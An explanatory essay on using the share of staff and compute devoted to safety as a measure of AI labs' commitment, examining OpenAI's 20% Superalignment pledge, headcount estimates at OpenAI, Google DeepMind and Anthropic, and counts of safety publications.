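# Safety staff and compute share as a measure of an AI lab's commitment to safety

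## What the safety share of staff and compute measures

The safety share of an AI lab is the fraction of its staff or computing power that goes to safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems controllable, honest and hard to misuse. Outsiders use it to judge frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies all say that safety matters to them, but this is easy to say, and few outsiders can see how the companies work. Skilled researchers and computing power are both scarce, so a company that assigns them to safety gives up other uses for them. The share also looks like a number that outsiders could check.

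### What a lab does with its compute

Compute means computing power, in practice mostly specialised chips, which labs use to train, study and run their models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 100,000 at the end of 2023.

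*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: inference for customers, which means running finished models to answer questions or write code; capability research, which makes models more capable; and safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead divides compute into research and development (R&D), inference for outsiders, inference inside the company, and monitoring. Monitoring includes safeguard classifiers, which are models that check other models' inputs and outputs for misuse.

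Most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data.

Safety teams also need compute to test their ideas. To test a method for detecting deception, for example, a researcher has to obtain a model that deceives, run the detector on it many times, change something and start again, preferably on a model about as capable as the ones customers use. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that, in AI research generally, a shortage of either people or chips limits how useful the other is.

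### Two fractions and their totals

The two shares are simple to define.

- Staff share = people working on safety ÷ people in a stated total
- Compute share = compute used for safety ÷ compute in a stated total

Much of the confusion about such figures comes from not stating the total or what counts as safety. For example, a hypothetical lab might have 2,000 employees, including 500 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. Its safety share is then 2.5% of all employees, or 10% of research staff. If the lab also counts 100 people who enforce its usage rules as safety staff, the share of all employees rises to 7.5%.

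The compute share also depends on what is counted. Gan's model starts with a hypothetical lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety research is therefore 5% of all compute but 9% of R&D compute (5 parts in 55). If 3 of the 45 parts used to serve customers run safeguard classifiers, counting those as safety raises the share of all compute to 8%. The share of R&D compute is useful for judging how the lab directs its research, and the share of all compute for judging how much it gives up for safety overall, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled.

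The safety share of compute also depends on what counts as the lab's total. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's AI compute, so the same safety work would be more than twice as large a share of Google DeepMind's compute as of Google's. Other labs rent most of their chips, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute that each developer uses, whoever owns it. A lab can also fix the total at a date, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then. As the lab's compute grows, that fixed amount becomes a smaller share of it.

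### The argument from cost

The case for taking either share seriously is an argument about cost. It goes roughly like this:

1. A chip or a researcher at work on safety is not, at that moment, serving customers or improving the product.
2. Labs are short of both, so the assignment costs them revenue or speed.
3. A lab that cared little about safety would not go on paying that cost.
4. Therefore a large safety share is evidence of commitment, in a way that a statement of good intentions is not.

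Economists call this kind of behaviour a costly signal, meaning an action that is worth the sacrifice only to someone who has the trait it signals.

The claims about scarcity are well supported, at least for compute. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its chips "a single, fungible pool", which it can move between research and paying customers, and adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan's model also gives a rough idea of what a lab gives up by raising its safety share. The modelled lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. If it raises its safety share from 5% to just under 15% by taking compute from customers, they lose 11.5% of the services they would have had over that period, or about two months' worth. If it halves its capability research instead, it finishes about four months late. Gan assumed some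 of the inputs and took others from a published scenario, so these are not estimates for any real company. Still, a firm in a race would not lightly accept either loss just for good publicity.

The claim about motive is less certain. A lab may fund safety research to recruit scientists who insist on it or to keep regulators calm. The spending is evidence of sincerity only if it would cost an insincere lab more than that lab would gain from it. The argument also depends on an unstated condition, that outsiders can see the cost. If nobody checks the percentage a company publishes, it is no better evidence than the company's other statements. Compute lends itself to checking. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D.

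### Four objections

A lab can cut its safety share and still do far more safety research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. By those estimates, a safety team with 2% of the 2025 stock would have had the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, compared with 10,000 for a team with 10% of the 2023 stock, and could have run many more experiments.

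The reply is that commitment concerns priorities. In this example, safety compute grows 3.4 times while all other compute grows more than eighteen times, and that other compute produces the models safety researchers must keep up with. Gan assumes a version of this in the model by making the pace of safety learning depend on the share of compute rather than the amount. The assumption is contestable, since an experiment on a given model needs the same number of chips whatever the rest of the company is doing. An outsider does best to ask for both the share and the total.

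A small safety team may also mean only that the lab has spread safety work across other teams. Engineers who harden a chatbot against misuse or test it before release may work in product teams and not be counted as safety researchers. Similarly, half of the safety learning in Gan's baseline needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying models it has already deployed.

Some safety work happens outside safety teams, which is a good reason to count work instead of teams. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log the type and chip-hours of each workload, so a safety experiment could count as safety work whichever team ran it. Until a lab keeps such records, outsiders can neither refute its claim that safety work is spread across its teams nor give that claim much weight. Safety staff outside dedicated teams also tend to report to managers who have products to ship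 and who can move them to other tasks without outsiders noticing.

Work that contributes to both safety and capability is harder to classify. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It also became a standard step in making commercial chatbots, so it could count as either. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on capability, but they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track what improves a model. They would therefore rather label harmless work "capabilities" than let capability work pass as something else.

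A strict count of safety work, which leaves out everything with a double purpose, seems the right choice for measuring commitment. A lab with no interest in safety would still fund work that improves its product, so such work is weak evidence of motive, however much good it does. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of R&D compute for one week of July 2026 is a strict count. It omits both mixed work and the compute for safety classifiers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Because a strict count gives only a minimum, the true amount of useful safety work may be much higher, and nobody outside the lab can tell by how much.

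Finally, the safety share measures inputs, not results. Fifty researchers may spend a year on an approach that fails, and a team with a tenth of the chips may have no say in whether a model is released. More compute does not reliably improve safety either. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that open safety problems, unlike capability problems, will not be solved simply by training bigger models, and that some may need breakthroughs. In Gan's baseline, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

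The objection is largely right, though low shares are more informative than high ones. A team with very few people or chips cannot run large experiments, however talented it is, while a large team may or may not be doing good work. Even a low compute share needs careful interpretation, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its figure. Judging power over releases requires different evidence, namely who in the company can delay a launch and whether anyone ever has.

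### Why a headcount alone misleads

People leave more public traces than chips do, which makes it tempting to judge a lab by the size of its safety team. A formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows what such a count can miss. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that the pace of AI R&D, meaning improvements in software and algorithms, varies as

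progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour and compute doubles output. If labour stays fixed and compute is halved, output falls to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its original level. With a tenth of the compute, it falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%. Two teams of equal size and talent could therefore differ almost threefold in output if one had ten times the compute of the other, a difference that headcount doesn't measure.

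The formula also implies that a team that lost half its compute would need about 1.76 times the labour to maintain its pace. Headcount would have to rise by more than that, because "labour" here means the speed at which the existing staff work, and Greenblatt holds that speeding people up is worth much more than hiring others like them.

Greenblatt devised this formula for AI software progress and for increases of less than thirtyfold, so it only illustrates how cuts might affect a safety team. The exponents are also low-confidence guesses, and Greenblatt finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute. A team left with a tenth of its compute would keep about half its output at an exponent of 0.3 and about a fifth at 0.7. The exponent probably varies at least that much within safety work, from theory that needs almost no compute to experiments that repeatedly retrain a large model.

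### The one-third target

The best-known proposal for how large the share should be comes from the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, in a paper released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They ask major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to safety and ethical use.

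The paper calls for at least a third of R&D budgets to go to safety, which is more specific than the slogan "a third for safety". A share of the R&D budget includes salaries as well as chips, but excludes the cost of serving customers. Safety is defined broadly, and includes interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), tests for dangerous capabilities, the reduction of bias and defences against AI-enabled attacks. The paper describes the sum as comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities, and contrasts it with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It gives no calculation behind the fraction, which is best read as a judgement about priorities.

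A compute share is therefore a poor test of whether a lab meets the one-third budget target. The lab in Gan's baseline uses 9% of its R&D compute for safety, and would miss the target by a wide margin if safety took the same share of its budget. The budget share could be higher, because a safety programme with many staff and few experiments takes a larger share of the budget than of the compute, and because the broad list includes work that a strict count would exclude. Even so, the lab would need a very large safety payroll to get from 9% to a third.

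## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge and what insiders reported

OpenAI made its compute pledge on 5 July 2023, three months before Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked companies for a third of their R&D budgets. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote that over the following four years the company would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. The two would lead a new team, called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the problem within four years.

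The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then scale up its work with as many chips as it could get. Leike said in episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023) that the deadline was mid-2027. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes posts in which he called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

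### What 20% could mean

The words "to date" mean the 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI (2023) kept that limit in an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, promising 20% of the compute it "had secured by June 2023". Other statements tended to omit it. Leike had posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". According to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record kept by a service that monitors company policies, an OpenAI page in May 2026 still described a Superalignment team and a commitment of "20% of our compute". The team had been gone for two years by then. Omitting the limit makes the promise sound much bigger than it was, because OpenAI's compute has grown so quickly.

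Even the full wording leaves the amount open. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. This person described three possible readings:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year, which adds up to 20%
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, with the bulk of the compute in the fourth

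Under the first reading, the safety researchers keep a fifth of the chips for four years. Under the other two, they get a fixed amount of chip-time, which they can use only once. The first reading therefore gives them four times as much compute as either of the others.

The table shows what each reading of the pledge would amount to if OpenAI's total compute tripled every year. The tripling and the 2% and 14% split in the last row are assumptions for illustration. Each percentage is a share of the compute OpenAI would have in that year, not of what it had in July 2023.

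| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (July 2023 = 100) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

So even on the most generous reading, OpenAI promised about 2% of the compute it would have over the whole period. Growth has probably been faster than this figure assumes. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 would have been 1.2% of what it had two years later.

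Leaving most of the compute until the fourth year could make sense if the team really expected to build an automated researcher first and scale it up afterwards, because it would then need most of its chips late. But the same schedule also suits a company that would rather not provide the compute, since nobody can show that it has broken the pledge until the four years end in July 2027.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

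The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after that month. OpenAI announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week.

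Leike explained the decision in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. He said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

This is a narrower complaint than people often attribute to him. Leike described an intermittent shortage over some months. The claim that OpenAI never delivered the 20% came from other people, whom Kahn did not name. Leike's account is stronger because he signed it and had run the team. However, he also had a dispute with his employer and soon joined Anthropic, a rival, as Fortune (2025) later noted. The move may have influenced what he has said since, though it is also consistent with him having meant what he wrote.

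OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports the company's explanation that it had integrated the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Holmes thought that the change might help but that critics had good reason to doubt it. Outsiders had no records they could use to check the company's explanation.

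Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and wrote of "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development, and less theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. In the passages Kahn quotes, they do not answer the complaint about compute.

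### What Fortune's sources described

Kahn's investigation appeared on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's posts. It is based on interviews with about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They also said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute to the team, which instead got its chips from the company's regular compute budget. OpenAI reassessed that budget every quarter, and the team's portion was far smaller than the pledge. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. By their account, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among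 those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The team still did some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the lack of compute prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after the fight over Altman's job, and they blamed the loss of Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One person said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be right if an early shortage later got worse, but the date matters for judging OpenAI's commitment. If the shortage began after the fight, OpenAI may have made the pledge in good faith and failed to keep it after an internal crisis that nobody foresaw.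 If OpenAI was already withholding compute in the summer of 2023, when the pledge was new and Sutskever was still in favour, it is much harder to believe that the leadership ever planned to deliver.

It is hard to know how far to trust six people who will not give their names, but they had understandable reasons for staying anonymous. Some feared for their jobs and others for their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources also gave details that OpenAI could easily have denied, including a budgeting procedure and the names of two executives.

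On the other hand, the six sources all knew the dispute through the team's work, and people on an underfunded project tend to think it deserves more. Every team in a lab short of chips has requests refused, so a refusal alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the team is already far below a budget the company has publicly announced, and the six accounts agree that this team was.

### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

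On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the percentage was.

Nine days later, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI would give at least a fifth of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said the previous July. Kwon likewise argued in his letter that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout OpenAI, not only one team. He referred to compute that the company "had secured" but gave no date, so a reader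 could easily take him to mean a fifth of all its compute. He also did not say how much compute safety work had received so far.

Critics objected that OpenAI had promised the compute to superalignment, not to safety in general. The July 2023 announcement supports them on the main point, because OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI has a partial defence, because it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected many teams to contribute. Another group at OpenAI could therefore have used some of the 20% within the terms, to study how to supervise systems smarter than people.

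But the announcement also separated this problem from the rest of safety. The new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. In October 2023 OpenAI described Superalignment and a second team, Preparedness, which would track severe misuse and similar dangers. It tied the 20% to Superalignment. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is a far larger category, which would include the testing of current models that Altman and Brockman wanted to expand, and perhaps safeguard classifiers. Counting such work would let the company meet the pledge with compute it would have used for its products anyway.

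### Where the figure of 1–2% comes from

Kahn's sources gave no figure for the compute the team received. A New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported one in April 2026. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

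The total here is "the company's compute", which most naturally means everything OpenAI had while the team existed, whereas the pledge refers to its stock in July 2023. It is unclear whether the four people included the chips that served customers. If they did, the team's share of R&D compute was higher. In a lab divided like the one in Gan's baseline, 1–2% of all compute is about 2–4% of R&D compute. If the four were counting chips, their figure overstates how much computing the team could do, because an old chip does less work per hour than a new one.

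In the passage, OpenAI disputes the team's belief that the company was reserving better hardware for profitable work, but it does not deny the 1–2% figure. Some of the four may have already spoken to Kahn in 2024, so the two groups can't be assumed to total ten separate witnesses.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the report is accurate, this is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, because it implies that a senior executive thought the pledge required a large share of the company's chips immediately, and that the company was not going to provide it. If Murati had understood the pledge as a small allowance for three years, followed by a larger one, she would have had little reason to call it unrealistic.

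Leike told the two reporters that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company can get that benefit on the day it announces a pledge, when researchers decide to stay or to apply, but it gives up almost nothing until it hands over the chips, which it may never do. Assigning scarce chips to safety is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than promising them. The promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the profile.

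Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the company's charitable mission, and the case went before a jury in the spring of 2026. The trial might have produced sworn evidence that settled the compute figures. Piedmont Exedra reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AI as capable as people. Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and she doubted that it could achieve its mission without the work of the safety teams it had closed. The article does not mention her addressing the 20%. It also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, when OpenAI dissolved Campbell's own team. Kahn's date of May 2024 is more reliable, since he was writing in the week it happened.

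Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek. Tech Brew reported that she quickly stopped Musk's lawyer when he tried to raise the New Yorker profile while questioning Altman. The 1–2% figure therefore still rests on the accounts of four anonymous people and the reporters' judgment that they were credible.

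### Did OpenAI break its promise?

If the four people were right, the answer depends on how one reads the pledge. The pledge and the New Yorker figure are percentages of different totals, so comparing them requires a conversion. If OpenAI's compute tripled smoothly over the year from July 2023, it averaged about 1.6 times its starting level during the team's ten months. On that assumption, 1–2% of the company's compute equaled roughly 1.6–3.3% of what it had secured by July 2023.

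On the first reading, the team should have had 20% and received at most a sixth of that. On the second, it should have had 5% and received between a third and two-thirds of that. On the third, OpenAI did not breach the pledge while the team existed, because that schedule allows 1% or 2% in the early years.

The third reading, though, fits badly with how the people involved behaved. Nobody seems to have told the team that its compute would arrive in the fourth year, although the team would have needed to know this to plan its research. Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, not that the compute would come later. And OpenAI closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left. OpenAI could reply that other groups have continued the work, which may be true, but it would have to show how much compute they used.

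OpenAI most likely did not give the Superalignment team what an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected, and probably did not try very hard to. It is unclear whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise, and it may never be clear. Keeping that promise would now take very little of the company's compute. In the tripling example, a company that had left 14 of its 20 points for the final year could deliver them with only about half a percent of its current compute. OpenAI may well use more than that on alignment research already. It could settle the matter before July 2027 by publishing the chip-hours that alignment research has used since July 2023, preferably checked by an outside auditor.

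## Counting safety staff and safety papers from outside

Outsiders cannot log a lab's chip-hours, but they can try to count its safety researchers and publications. In her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

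The labs varied widely around the average. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

Olson called the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat lists the method as undisclosed. Mentat also points out that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and that the column does not specify which of them it counts. The 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the 11,000 built models, safety staff would equal about 7% of that group.

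### Sixteen people or two hundred at OpenAI

An earlier count at OpenAI was far smaller. In August 2024, three months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people). He said departures had cut the group to about 16, and described people giving up one by one rather than leaving in an organised walkout.

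OpenAI would have had to expand the group more than twelvefold in 19 months to get from 16 people to 200 by March 2026. It has probably hired some safety researchers since 2024, but a difference in definition more likely explains most of the gap. Kokotajlo counted people concerned with the long-term risks of very capable AI. The 200 makes more sense if it also includes people who test and police current products.

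Estimates for the whole field have the same problem. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety worldwide, and about 500 more on governance and other non-technical work. He reached such totals by listing organisations, estimating the number of staff at each and adding them up. If Olson had used the same definition as McAleese, the four labs she counted would have employed around 60% of the world's technical safety researchers. That is possible, but she may have counted more kinds of work.

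A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. This unit is fairer than a headcount but harder to estimate from outside. If 200 engineers at a lab each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they amount to 20 full-time equivalents, but someone counting job titles would record either none of them or all 200.

OpenAI has continued to open and close safety teams since Kokotajlo's count. It formed a team called Mission Alignment in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on a blog very critical of the labs, reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other jobs in the company and that its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's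 *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*.

It is unclear whether the seven were safety researchers. One of the two posts describes their task as making sure that OpenAI's work benefits humanity, and the other as making models reliably follow human intent. Only the second task is clearly safety research. Either way, seven people are 3.5% of 200, so closing a whole team could change the count by less than the error in Olson's estimate.

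Individual departures may also matter much more than their number suggests. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers responsible for guardrails at leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly quit within a week that February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Later in October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts (*OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

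The three are in a dispute with their former employer, and their warning is a prediction about how other people will behave. But if they are right, a headcount would not show the damage, because OpenAI could replace all three and researchers who had learned to keep quiet would still count as safety staff.

### How sales hiring lowers the share

The share of a lab's staff who work on safety can also fall while the safety team stays the same size. Epoch AI's 2026 study of job postings at the leading labs found that they were hiring more people to work with customers, particularly in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. These jobs increase the total number of employees without replacing safety jobs.

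OpenAI's hiring plans show how much growth could lower the share of staff who work on safety. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, with the new jobs mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. If 200 people worked on safety in March, their share was 4.4%. With the same 200 people among 8,000 employees, it would be 2.5%. OpenAI would have to hire about 156 more safety staff to keep the share at 4.4%.

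Hiring salespeople does not change the share of research staff who work on safety. The share of all employees is still useful, because a company with many more customers has more misuse to prevent.

Epoch AI warns that job postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not the people it has. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or brand new. Postings are better evidence of a company's direction than of its staff numbers. For example, OpenAI had 21 open roles related to custom chips, while Anthropic, which had no chip-design effort of its own, had none.

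### The size of Google DeepMind's safety teams

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about 20 months. Its leaders put its size at the time at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted as part of the team. This is the best figure available because it comes from people who knew everyone on the team, but even they gave a range whose upper end is about 1.7 times its lower end.

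The 30 to 50 people did not include staff working on the safety of present-day products or on adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to trick. Shah's February 2025 hiring post for Google DeepMind also separates the team's costs from those of the AI governance team, support for outside testers, and researchers improving reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of safety research, counts more kinds of work as safety. Its list of safety teams includes a mitigations team, whose work ranges from training models to refuse harmful requests to banning accounts.

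Olson counted 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, and probably fewer than half of them, roughly 85 at most, were at DeepMind. In the February 2025 post, Shah thought that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than DeepMind. In December 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so the gap had probably not closed.

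The total is just as uncertain. Subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 employees and Anthropic's 2,000 (Olson, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, 2026) from Olson's 11,000 leaves about 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. Olson wrote in the same February column that Google as a whole had 183,000. The table shows the safety team's share of staff for three possible team sizes. It treats all 4,500 as DeepMind employees and assumes, for illustration, that 1,500 people work on frontier models.

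| Total used | 30 safety staff | 50 safety staff | 85 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 people on frontier models (assumed) | 2% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 4,500 people at Google DeepMind | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 183,000 people at Google | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The smaller sizes date from 2024 and the totals from 2026, so none of these shares is a measurement. But they show how two people could quote shares for the same lab that differ more than a hundredfold without either making an arithmetic mistake. The middle row is closest to what Olson seems to have done. If she had counted all of Google instead of DeepMind, the share for her four companies would have been about 0.2% instead of 3.4%.

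The same subtraction gives Anthropic between 85 and 140 safety staff, if DeepMind had at least 30. That would be 4–7% of 2,000 employees, probably the highest share of the four. But Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's workforce at 1,500, which would make the share 6–9%.

Since 2024 it has become even harder to tell where DeepMind's safety work ends. The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how it will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Shah and Farquhar write that Shah's team did much of the work under the framework when Google published the first version in 2024, but that by July 2026 this work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". Google's security teams had helped build systems that monitor AI agents inside the company, and Shah's researchers were working with the teams that train Gemini, Google's main family of models, to make the current versions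 better aligned.

Shah and Farquhar give details for the claim that safety work happens throughout the company, naming the projects and describing how the work moved. Anyone who tracked only the team's size would have missed the expansion. But they give no headcount for either the team or the wider effort, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the "huge number of teams" amounts to 20 full-time equivalents or 500.

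Headcount may nevertheless be a better measure for this team than for Superalignment, which was short of chips. In the February 2025 post, Shah wrote that compute was not holding back any of the team's projects. He expected a percentage increase in people, up to 25%, to have about ten times the impact of the same increase in compute. In Greenblatt's formula, that ratio would mean exponents of about 0.91 for labour and 0.09 for compute, compared with Greenblatt's guesses of 0.55 and 0.45 for AI research in general. The ratio applies to a team with plenty of chips, and would change if Google took most of them away.

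Shah also argues that the team's history is evidence of commitment. DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when being visibly associated with the subject hurt one's prospects, so they can't have taken it up for the sake of their reputation. The company has had a safety team since 2016. The argument is good for the founders but weaker for Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 and now has far more at stake in Gemini. Shah partly concedes this, writing that not everyone with a say takes AGI safety seriously and that more pressing matters push it aside to at least some degree.

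### Counting papers instead of people

An advantage of counting publications is that anyone can repeat the count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), by Lennart Finke, uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023.

Finke collected the title and date of each item and gave the titles to a Gemini model, which assigned each one a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or no. For each company, he fitted a curve made of joined straight lines, with 90% confidence intervals, to estimate the chance that an item published at a given time was about safety.

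The safety share of posts was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, while at Anthropic it showed what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend". He concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its record around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

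Finke warns against comparing DeepMind's share directly with the other two. A research index lists papers of all kinds, while a company blog shows what the company wants visitors to see, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. He also says the method's biggest fault is that it treats every item as equal, so a short post counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year.

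The finding about Anthropic has a more specific weakness, which is that Finke's program did not search the separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The program missed more than a dozen safety posts, a large number relative to a sample of 86. Most date from 2024 and 2025, so omitting them lowers the safety share in the years when Finke found a decline. A corrected count may still show the decline, but the published count is poor evidence for it.

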